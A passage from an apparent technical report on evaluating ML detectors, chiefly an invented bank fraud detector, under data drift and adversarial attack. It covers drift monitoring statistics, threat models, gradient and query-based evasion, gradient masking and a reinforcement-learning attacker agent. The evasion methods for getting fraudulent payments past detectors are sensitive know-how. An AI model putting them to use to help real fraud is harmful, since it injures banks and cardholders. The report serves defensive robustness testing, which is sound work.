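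The ranking can change again with a longer replay. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps, training models on those from 2014 and testing up to 2018. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 in cross-validation to 0.47 when the data was split by date, and the deep learning model's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Studies of network intrusion detection disagree in similar ways. In *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, Le (2026) found careful studies that each ranked a different type of algorithm first, and argues that differences in test methods explain this better than the algorithms do.

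These declines in malware detection combine drift with attack, so errors on harmless data are a better guide to benign drift. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) studied detectors of the random-looking domain names that malware generates to contact its controllers. They trained existing detectors on one year and tested them on each later year up to 2025. The detectors missed more malware over time. They also flagged more legitimate names, because naming habits change and about a third of the entries on a list of popular sites are new each year. Their own detector wrongly flagged "jgpnis", which stands for the public transport of Niš in Serbia. Retraining on recent data helped only briefly, as models trained on 2023 data got worse within a year or two.

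A bank's own history is mixed in the same way, because it includes whatever fraudsters did in response to the detector running at the time.

### A holiday season

Suppose the invented bank replays last December's payments. Customers are buying presents, often for larger amounts and from shops they have never used, and the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%. Recall stays at 90%, and for simplicity we assume the numbers of frauds and honest payments don't change.

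| | Ordinary month | December |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Frauds missed | 500 | 500 |
| False alarms | 9,950 | 19,900 |
| Precision | 31% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 98.955% | 97.96% |

Accuracy falls by almost one percentage point without any attack, about twenty times as much as it would if the model missed another 500 frauds.

The holiday still adds work for investigators, who must deal with 24,400 alerts instead of 14,450 to find the same number of frauds. A bank that learns this from a replay can hire extra staff or raise the detector's threshold for December, though raising the threshold would probably let more fraud through.

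### Simulating changes that have not happened

The simplest way to simulate a shift is to give some of the existing test examples more weight. Suppose a new payment app accounts for 0.1% of payments today and the bank expects 20% next year. In a test set of 100,000 payments, each of the 100 payments from the app would need about 200 times its present weight. Those 100 payments would then account for a fifth of the result, but the bank would expect them to include an average of only 0.5 frauds, which is too few to estimate recall.

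van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation*, propose generating synthetic test data instead. Their recipe is as follows.

1. Train a generative model on the real test data, so that it can fill in the remaining features and the label when given a value for one feature.
2. Choose a shift, such as raising every customer's age by five years.
3. Draw values from the shifted distribution and have the generator complete the records.
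4. Measure the deployed model's performance on them, then repeat with larger and smaller shifts.

Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators independently and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. In their experiments, this gave better estimates under shift than reweighting or resampling the real data. But the generators have no information beyond the real data, and help only by carrying over patterns from well-covered regions to sparse ones. The method also assumes that the relation between the shifted feature and everything else stays the same, and they leave concept shift out of scope. For a payment app with no records, a bank would do better to run a small pilot and label the results.

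The replayed and simulated months together give an average. If condition j holds for a share π_j of the time and the model's error rate is then R_j, the expected error rate is

$$\bar R=\sum_j \pi_j R_j$$

Over eleven ordinary months and one December, the detector's accuracy averages 98.87%. Passing a drift test supports this kind of claim about average performance across the changes that the tester replayed or simulated, weighted by how often each occurs. The weights π_j do not hold under attack, because an attacker can make a rare condition common.

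### Measuring how far live data have moved

After release, many operators compare each month's inputs with those of a reference month, because this needs no labels. The population stability index (PSI) divides a feature into bands. If p_b is the share of reference inputs in band b and q_b the current share, then

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_b (q_b-p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

Suppose 60% of payments are normally under $50, 30% are between $50 and $200, and 10% are larger, and that in December the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The population stability index (PSI) for this change is 0.09. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a common industry rule of thumb that treats values above 0.2 as drift, so this change would raise no alarm. But if the fraud detector wrongly flags one in ten honest payments above $200 and no others, the holiday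 shift alone doubles its false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. PSI also misses any change within a band, such as large payments growing from $300 to $3,000.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bands. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_x\,|F_P(x)-F_Q(x)|$$

Here F_P(x) is the share of reference inputs at or below x, and F_Q(x) is the share of current ones. In the December example, D is at least 0.10, since 90% of payments used to be $200 or less and now 80% are. With a million payments in each month, a gap of about 0.002 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test will flag nearly every month as different. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which all the KS tests were highly significant and none of the changes mattered in practice. A serious change can also produce only a small D. Frauds make up 0.5% of the invented bank's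 payments, so even a complete change in their amounts could add at most 0.005 to D.

Analysts usually apply PSI and the KS statistic to one feature at a time, and then neither can register a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all payments are foreign and half happen at night. If foreign payments move from daytime to night and domestic ones from night to daytime, both features keep exactly the same distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs instead:

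$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)]$$

In this formula, x and x′ are independent draws from the reference data, z and z′ are independent draws from the current data, and k measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is k(a,b) = exp(−‖a−b‖²/2s²), where the analyst sets the scale s. MMD is above zero if inputs from the same period resemble each other more than they resemble inputs from the other period. MMD can miss a shift if s is so small that no two inputs count as similar, or so large that they all do. It also becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows. Comparing every pair among a million payments is very slow, so analysts work with samples.

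All three statistics ignore labels, so none can detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct answers for the same inputs change. When Solozobov changed only the labels in data on 1.37 million loans, the results from four label-free monitors necessarily stayed the same in every period. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests waiting until some labels arrive, then testing for a change in class proportions and, if there is none, for a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

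Alarms over harmless shifts are the opposite problem. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, monitor how much predictive models disagree on new inputs, aiming to raise an alarm only when the shift is likely to hurt performance. Any monitor also needs to be tested itself, and Pfahringer and Bifet (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, provide a pattern for doing so. They inserted known abrupt and gradual changes into seven real datasets and scored 14 detectors on whether they raised the alarm and how soon. Such tests have no agreed standard yet, and *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (2026) criticizes existing studies for differing even on what counts as an alarm.

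### Estimating accuracy before the labels arrive

An operator would rather know the error rate than the size of a shift. Importance weighting estimates it from old labelled data, by giving more weight to the inputs that have become more common:

$$\widehat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]$$

The sum runs over n labelled reference inputs, and p and q are the old and new densities of the inputs. The estimate is sound under covariate shift, where each kind of input keeps its old chance of being a fraud, provided the reference data include every kind of input that now occurs. Under label shift, the tester would reweight the classes instead.

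The two assumptions can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose the bank has no December labels and sees only that alerts have risen from 14,450 to 24,400.

| What the bank assumes has stayed the same | Real frauds among the alerts | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of fraud among alerts and among passed payments | 7,599 | 98.27% |
| Recall and the false alarm rate | 14,562 | 98.85% |
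| Recall and the number of frauds (the true case here) | 4,500 | 97.96% |

The second assumption leads to the conclusion that fraud has more than tripled, when in fact people are buying presents. A bank with access to all the features could rule out some explanations, but not always enough of them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be calculated only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together uniquely determine the probability of each label given each input. They also give an example in which covariate shift and label shift produce identical inputs but different error rates. Therefore, no single method can work for every kind of shift.

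Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical method, average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy from the model's confidence in its answers. On labelled reference data, the tester finds the threshold t for which the share of inputs with confidence below t equals the error rate. The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new inputs with confidence below the same t. In an ordinary month the invented detector makes 10,450 errors, so the tester sets t so that 10,450 payments fall below it. If 20,400 fall below it in December, the estimated accuracy is 97.96%, which is correct. But if payments for presents look so much like fraud that the detector flags them with high confidence, the count hardly changes and the estimate stays near 98.955%. On collections of images and other data with several kinds of shift, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate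 as those of earlier methods.

A simpler estimate of accuracy is the model's average stated confidence. This works if predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many simulated cases of covariate shift, but that the best choice depended heavily on the case.

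*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for tabular data that can also estimate recall and precision, which a fraud team needs more than accuracy. In a presentation, Kivimäki (2025) reported that the method gave the best estimates of all those tested on over 900 combinations of dataset and model. He also said it may fail under concept shift or when inputs fall outside the range of the reference data. A new kind of fraud could easily involve both.

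### Separating changes in customers from faults in the data

A fault in currency conversion could also explain the bank's December figures. If the fault made one payment in ten look larger than it was, the PSI would again be 0.09. The bank would then need to repair the conversion, since retraining the model on faulty amounts would make little sense.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the usual estimates of a model's performance go wrong when they assume the wrong source of drift. Its example is a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, in which case more of them will cancel, or because a failed link between two tables has filled in zeros, in which case they will behave as before. Importance weighting estimated the model's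 F1 to within 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed, but was off by 0.16 after the failed link. Optimal transport, which matches each new record to an old one and assumes the outcome is unaffected, was off by 0.41 when behaviour had changed and by 0.05 after the failed link. With both changes at once, importance weighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while assuming that F1 had not changed was off by only 0.06.

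The paper's own method reproduces both the data faults and the population shift on old data with known labels. If age is now missing from 60% of records, the tester deletes it from 60% of the old records and fills the gaps the way the live system does. The tester then reweights the old records to match the current population, using only features the fault did not affect, such as country. Next, the tester runs the model on the altered records and scores its answers against the old labels. Running the test again without one of the faults gives an estimate of how much repairing it would improve the model's performance, which is the counterfactual in the paper's title.

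Leest and colleagues tried this on twelve public datasets with different populations and on three datasets ordered by time, with six kinds of simulated fault. The table shows the average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| Estimate | Twelve datasets | Subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
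| Importance weighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Both changes reproduced | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

The combined method was usually the best for other faults and metrics too, but not always. For F1 on the loans with missing data, the combined method had an error of 3.39 points, while assuming no change gave an error of 2.90. The main experiments also favoured the method by giving it full information about every fault. When four faults occurred at once and the method had information about only some of them, its estimates were worse, but they improved with each fault identified.

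A simulated twelve-week run of the subscription model included five temporary faults, and labels arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the link to users' profiles failed for a large share of records, but repairing it would have gained little, and a less conspicuous error in payment types mattered most. In week 12, correcting out-of-date listening figures would have lowered F1. The method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of users cancelling nearly doubled. The injected faults had not caused it, and reweighting on the available features did not reproduce its effect, so the operator would have had to wait for the labels to discover it.

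## Describing the adversary and attacking single inputs

An adversarial test has to start from a description of the attacker, whereas a drift test can start from records of how data changed in the past. The description is necessary because robust accuracy depends on A(x), the set of inputs the attacker could submit in place of x. This description is called the threat model, and it is a written statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and resources, and of what the adversary can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove.

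### Filling in a threat model

The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) provides terms for most of the form. It lists three attacker goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the model give wrong answers that suit them. In a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts information about the model or its training data. A fraudster who wants a payment to go through is aiming at an integrity violation, and evasion is one way to achieve it. Another is poisoning, which corrupts the training data and needs different tests.

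The taxonomy also lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control of the training data, the model, the source code and the test data (the inputs that the deployed model receives). Query access lets an attacker submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Label limit describes an attacker who can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. Evasion requires control of the test data, and fraudsters have this control over their own payments.

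A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and grey-box attackers fall in between. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences and found that researchers use these terms inconsistently. It quotes one paper whose "white box" attacker cannot see the training data, and another that calls almost the same attacker "gray-box". Writing down what the attacker knows is therefore safer than relying on the label.

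The form below describes two attackers of the invented fraud detector. One is the fraudster the bank expects, and the other is a stronger attacker used for testing.

| Entry | Likely fraudster | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity violation by evasion: the detector passes a fraudulent payment of at least $200 | Same |
| Knowledge | Black-box: knows that a detector exists and roughly how honest customers pay | White-box: knows the model, its weights and its training data |
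| Access | Controls their own payments and sees only whether each one goes through | Controls their own payments and sees every score |
| Allowed changes | Any amount from $200 to $500, any hour in the next two days, any of 40 merchants; no change to the card's history before the theft | Same |
| Query budget | 300 payment attempts | Unlimited, on a copy of the detector |
| Cost | $600 for 60 stolen cards, plus a week's work | Not limited |

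The goal has to include the $200 minimum. Without it, a tester might find that the detector passes $1 payments and count each one as a successful attack, although no thief would bother making them.

The cost entry is based on the assumption that a stolen card costs $10 and allows five attempts before the bank blocks it, so each attempt costs $2. An attack that needs 1,000 attempts costs $2,000, which a thief recovers with seven payments of $300. An attack that needs 100,000 attempts uses up 20,000 cards and costs $200,000. A gang would recover that only if it could make at least 667 payments of $300 before the bank closed the gap.

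The number of queries measures only part of an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing. Of the 88 papers in the review, only three put a cost in dollars on an attack or defence, and none counted people's time.

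### Changes that no real payment can match

Software converts each payment into a list of features, and the detector scores only that list. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) use "problem space" for the real objects and "feature space" for the lists. They write φ for the conversion, so a payment z has the features x = φ(z).

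Reversing the conversion is often impossible. Suppose the average payment on a stolen card is $50, and the features include the amount and the ratio of the amount to that average. A payment of $400 has a ratio of 8. An attack on the list of features might find that the detector would pass the payment if the ratio were 4 and the amount were still $400. But that list describes a card with an average payment of $100, and the thief cannot change what the cardholder bought last month. The thief can bring the ratio down to 4 by spending only $200, but this changes the amount too. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result of a real change T as

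$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta^*+\eta$$

where δ* is the change the attacker wanted and η contains the side effects of making it in the real world. Here δ* lowers the ratio by 4 and η lowers the amount by $200. The side effects may help the attacker or hurt them, and in domains such as software it is generally infeasible to calculate them in advance.

Financial records contain many such links. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of robustness tests for financial models, notes, for example, that amounts must stay positive and that the fields of a loan record may have to satisfy an equation. It adds that a system can often reject an invalid record before it reaches the model. A tester who counts invalid records as successful attacks will therefore exaggerate the danger.

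Pierazzi and colleagues give four conditions that the designer of a realistic attack has to spell out.

1. **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the change. The fraudster can change amount, time and merchant.
2. **Preserved meaning.** The altered object must still do what the attacker wants. Malware must still run its malicious code, and the thief must still receive goods worth stealing.
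3. **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Forty payments of exactly $499 in one evening might pass the model and still catch an investigator's eye.
4. **Survival of preprocessing.** The change must still be there after any cleaning that happens before the model runs. If the bank's software merges all branches of a shop into one merchant, switching branches achieves nothing.

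They found that earlier attacks on Android malware detectors fell short of these conditions. One only added entries such as permissions to an app's declaration file, and a defender could remove these by looking for permissions the app never uses. Their own attack copies working code from harmless apps into a malicious one. It only adds code, so the malicious part keeps working. In experiments with about 170,000 apps, it got malware past Drebin, the classifier from the drift tests above, and past a version of Drebin hardened against evasion. Each altered app took a few minutes on average to produce.

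The paper also proves that a real attack can exist only if there is an attack on the features that obeys the feature constraints. If a tester can show that no such attack on the features exists, the model is safe from that attacker. Failing to find one in a search is much weaker evidence of safety. Conversely, an attack on the features guarantees a real one if the attacker can change every feature by any permitted amount. Someone editing the pixels of an image file can come close to this, but the fraudster can't change a card's history so freely.

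For a single payment, the tester can avoid the difficulty by working with real payments from the start. The form allows 301 whole-dollar amounts, 48 hours and 40 merchants, or 577,920 possible payments. If a copy of the detector scores 10,000 payments a second, trying them all takes about a minute and gives the exact worst case for that card. There are about 334 billion possible sequences of two payments, and trying them all would take more than a year at the same speed. This is one reason to train an agent to choose a series of payments.

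### What attackers do in practice

Much of the research on evasion assumes a white-box attacker who uses the model's gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that criminals work this way. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that came from gradient calculations. The cropped and blurred phishing pages mentioned earlier came from the same study. According to their conference slides, the phishing detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone, and the vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted, which are mostly drift as this report uses the term.

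Apruzzese and colleagues also object that researchers attack only the model, when criminals have to face the whole system around it. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and the early ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Because the final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, a spammer may get no usable feedback and may not even know that a model was involved. Under these conditions, they expect attackers to choose the cheapest method that works.

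*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot see a network intrusion detector's gradients or query it freely, and that the most practical attacks on such systems are simple changes made blind. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all the threat models it examined apply to systems in use, but that research often assumes attackers have access they would rarely have.

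The evidence about real attackers is incomplete, however, because the phishing study examined only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. A well-optimised attack would produce a page that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence, so the sample would have excluded it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove whether they do.

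Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers follow the same rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, and keep only the key secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A detector's weights meet neither condition well, because retraining takes time and every answer reveals something about the model.

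Another reason is that many fraudsters guessing at random can find a gap without using gradients, even if the detector stays secret. Suppose exactly one of the 577,920 possible payments gets past the detector. A fraudster who guesses 300 times has about one chance in 1,900 of finding it. If 2,000 fraudsters each guess 300 times, independently and at random, the chance that at least one finds it is about 65%, and that fraudster can tell the others. The bank can find the same gap in a minute on its own copy of the detector.

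The bank needs both a white-box test and a realistic one. The white-box test finds gaps, and if a thorough one finds nothing, weaker attackers limited to the same changes will find nothing either. The realistic test shows which gaps are practical for an attacker to exploit, and so which to close first. The bank can sometimes close a gap without changing the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many threats are too unlikely to justify the cost of a robust model, or have a better remedy outside machine learning. For example, the bank might limit refused attempts per card.

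### Four ways to search for an adversarial input

When there are too many options to list, as with images and programs, the tester has to search for an input that increases the loss. The 0-or-1 loss from earlier can't guide this search because it stays the same until the model's answer changes. Most attacks start instead from the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the detector gives a fraudulent payment a 0.8 probability of fraud, the loss is 0.22. If a change to the payment lowers that probability to 0.3, the loss rises to 1.20, so the tester can see that the search is making progress.

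The simplest attack takes one step along the gradient:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓℓ has one entry for each feature, which shows how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every feature with a non-zero entry moves by the full permitted amount ε, up or down. The adversary made this change against the linear model with 10,000 features, and no other change of that size could lower the score further.

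Most models are not linear, and then a single large step can miss. Suppose a fraudster may delay a payment by up to ten hours, and the probability of fraud that the detector gives after a delay of t hours is

$$s(t)=0.3+0.02\,(t-5)^2$$

with an alert for anything above 0.5. An immediate payment scores 0.8. At that point the score falls as the delay grows, so a one-step attack waits the full ten hours, and the score is 0.8 again. One-hour steps that follow the gradient reach 0.48 after two hours and 0.3 after five.

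Projected gradient descent takes small steps like these and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{A(x)}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}\,\ell(f(x_i),y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any point outside the allowed set to a nearby point inside it. For an image, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this method. The attack starts from a random point in the allowed set and may take 1,000 steps. Payments need more elaborate attacks because merchant categories, such as grocer and jeweller, have no values between them. *FraudBench* lists attacks that repair the record after gradient updates, and others that evolve a collection of valid records without using gradients.

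An attacker who cannot see the target's gradient can use a surrogate model g, find the worst input for that, and submit it to the target f:

$$x'=\arg\max_{u\in A(x)}\ell(g(u),y),\qquad\text{successful if } f(x')\neq y$$

Such attacks often work even if the two models have different architectures and training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that found that whether an attack transfers depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, and inputs that it gets wrong with high confidence. The two linear models whose weights agree in sign for 7,500 of 10,000 features show why confidence matters, because changes chosen for one model have half the effect on the other. Suppose both scores start 1,000e above the threshold. Changing every feature by just over 0.1e defeats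 the surrogate but leaves the target's score about 500e above the threshold. The attacker needs a little over 0.2e to defeat both.

Finally, an attacker can search using only the target's answers. If these include a score s, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\approx\frac{s(x+d\,e_j)-s(x-d\,e_j)}{2d}$$

In this formula, d is a small amount and eⱼ stands for a change in feature j alone. Each feature takes two queries, so one full estimate for an image of 3,072 numbers takes 6,144. Methods that use fewer queries estimate the gradient from random combinations of changes.

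If the target returns only a decision, the attacker can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the one they want, keeping only the steps that leave the model wrong. For example, with a single feature, if the detector passes a fraudulent payment of $200, refuses one of $500 and has a single cut-off in between, the attacker can find the cut-off to within a dollar in nine attempts by repeatedly halving the interval. In a real system, the attempts also become part of the card's recent history, so the cut-off may move during the search.

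Estimates of how many queries such attacks need vary widely. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that more than 100,000 was not unusual for a black-box attack on images, whereas Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested published methods against image classifiers in live cloud services and found them less effective than research papers had reported. It attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure the attacks. A bank should therefore measure the number of queries on its own system instead of relying on published figures.

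### How a weak attack makes a model look strong

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Suppose the bank's software starts rounding the time of each payment to the nearest four hours before scoring it, and the immediate payment in the timing example falls exactly on a four-hour mark. Paying a few minutes later no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero, projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point, and the tester records no successes. But a thief who waits four hours gets a score of 0.32, and the payment goes through.

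Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and found that seven depended on it. Some used operations with no useful gradient, like the rounding here. Others added randomness, so the gradient changed with every run. Still others passed the input through so many stages of calculation that the gradient became too small or too large to be useful.

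Each problem had a remedy. For an operation r that leaves its input nearly unchanged, Athalye and colleagues ran the defended model as normal but calculated the gradient as if r were not there:

$$\nabla_x\,s(r(x))\approx\nabla_u\,s(u)\Big|_{u=r(x)}$$

In the timing example, this restores the slope of −0.2 per hour at the start. The attack moves one hour at a time, and after at most three steps the rounded delay is four hours and the payment passes. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. With 100 independent draws, the random error in the average is a tenth of that in a single draw. Where the gradient vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem using other variables to avoid the long calculation.

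These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set. Without the adversarial training that some designers had added, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy and two more to 5% and 9%. One of the two defences outside this group of seven, a form of adversarial training, still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

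Designers of defences responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular target and its defences. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the defences turned out to add no protection.

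No new technique was necessary. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. One defence set all but the largest values in each layer of the network to zero, so that tiny changes in the input caused large jumps inside the network and made the gradient useless. When gradients were this hard to use, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes got better results from a search that used only the model's answers. Several designers had also combined their defence with adversarial training, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone because the attack that supplied the training examples was too weak.

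Some tests have used a loss that did not match the attacker's goal. Suppose a bank refuses a payment if either of two detectors scores it above 0.5, and the tester searches for the payment with the lowest total score. A payment that scores 0.1 and 0.6 totals 0.7, while one that scores 0.45 on both totals 0.9. Even a perfect search would choose the first payment, which the bank refuses, over the second, which would succeed. Minimising the higher of the two scores would find the second payment.

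Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. The problem has continued since the image classifiers of 2020. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that defences tested on fixed sets of attacks failed against adaptive attackers. Adversarial training has survived such tests better than most methods, but it lowers clean accuracy and, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out, scales poorly to large models.

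### Checking the strength of the attack

A tester can identify many weak attacks by comparing their results. Suppose the bank's tester attacks each of 1,000 frauds that the detector catches. The attack success rate is the share that the detector misses after the attack.

| Attack in the invented test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 random allowed changes per payment | 22% |
| One gradient step | 9% |
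| 100 projected steps | 6% |
| 200 projected steps | 6% |
| 100 projected steps, with twice the range of amounts | 5% |
| 100 projected steps, with no limits on the changes | 12% |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 31% |

If the tester reported only the projected attack, the detector would seem to withstand 94% of attacks by a white-box attacker. The other rows show that this attack is faulty, perhaps because of a rounded feature or an unsuitable loss. The tester should find the fault, fix it and rerun the attack.

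Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting success for each input across all the attacks, so a fraud counts as a success for the attacker if any attack within the threat model gets it through. In the example, the attacker's success rate is therefore at least 31%, and it is higher if random changes worked on some payments where the transferred attack failed.

The checks below come mainly from Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues warn against following such a list mechanically, because a worthless defence could pass every item on theirs. The projected attack in the example passes the last check only because it is stuck, so extra steps make no difference. For an attack that works, extra effort usually helps until the gains level off, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found when it let an attack examine more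 candidates at each step.

| Check | Why a sound attack should pass | Projected attack in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises with the budget for changes | A larger allowed set contains every option in the smaller one | Fails: 6% falls to 5% |
| An unlimited attack succeeds almost always | Without limits, the attacker can copy an honest payment that the detector passes | Fails: 12% |
| The attack beats random changes with the same number of tries | A search that uses information about the model should do better than guessing | Fails: 6% against 22% |
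| White-box attacks do at least as well as black-box ones | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too | Fails: 6% against 31% |
| Repeated steps do at least as well as one step | Small steps can follow a gradient that changes direction | Fails: 6% against 9% |
| Doubling the number of steps adds almost nothing | The search has had enough time to finish | Passes: 6% both times |

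## Building an adversarial agent

A gradient attack or a query search works on one input and starts over with the next. A fraudster with 60 stolen cards can instead learn from the first few which payments tend to go through, and apply what they learned to the rest.

An adversarial agent chooses a series of actions, so it can account for how each one affects the next. For example, a refused payment stays in the card's history and makes the next payment look more suspicious. The agent also decides when to query the target, which matters when the bank blocks a card after five attempts.

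The agent also carries what it learns on one card over to the next. Repeated halving takes up to nine attempts to find a cut-off between $200 and $500, which is more than a single card allows. An agent that has practised on thousands of simulated cards may have learned that the cut-off is usually near $250 or near $400, so two attempts may be enough.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The standard mathematical model for this is a Markov decision process, which has the parts below.

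| Part | General meaning | In the fraud test |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the agent has to go on when it chooses | The draft payment, the refusals so far on this card, and the attempts and hours left |
| Action | What the agent can do next | Change the draft's amount, hour or merchant, or submit it |
| Transition | How an action changes the state | A change alters the draft, and a refusal uses up an attempt |
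| Reward | A number the agent receives after each action | Positive for a payment that passes, negative for refusals and changes |
| Policy | The probability of each action in each state | A neural network that takes the state and gives these probabilities |

Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in one run:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

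Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Strictly, the state should contain everything that affects what happens next. A thief cannot see the cardholder's past purchases, so the agent sees only part of it. The record of refusals makes up for some of the missing information.

### An agent for the fraud detector

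The tester first turns the threat model for the likely fraudster into rules. One run, or episode, covers one stolen card. It ends when a payment of at least $200 passes, when the bank refuses a fifth attempt, or when two days have gone by. The state may contain only what this fraudster could see. Adding the detector's score to the state would simulate a stronger attacker.

The threat model allows 577,920 different payments, which is too many to treat as separate actions, so the agent adjusts a payment in small steps, which are easier to learn. It can raise or lower the amount by $50, move the payment an hour earlier or later, pick one of the 40 merchants, or submit, which makes 45 actions. In any given state, some actions are impossible, such as raising the amount above $500. The tester sets their probability to zero, a technique called action masking.

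The tester next builds a simulator in which the agent can practise. The simulator needs a surrogate detector, which the tester trains on data that the target has not used, and code that mimics the bank's other systems, such as by updating the card's history and blocking the card after five refusals.

Then the tester chooses the rewards. Suppose a payment that passes adds 100 points, a refusal subtracts 10 and a change to the draft subtracts 1. Here are two episodes that both end in success.

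| Step | Submits at once | Prepares first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submits, refused: −10 | Lowers the amount: −1 |
| 2 | Lowers the amount: −1 | Changes the merchant: −1 |
| 3 | Changes the merchant: −1 | Submits, passes: +100 |
| 4 | Submits, passes: +100 | |
| Return, with γ = 1 | 88 | 98 |

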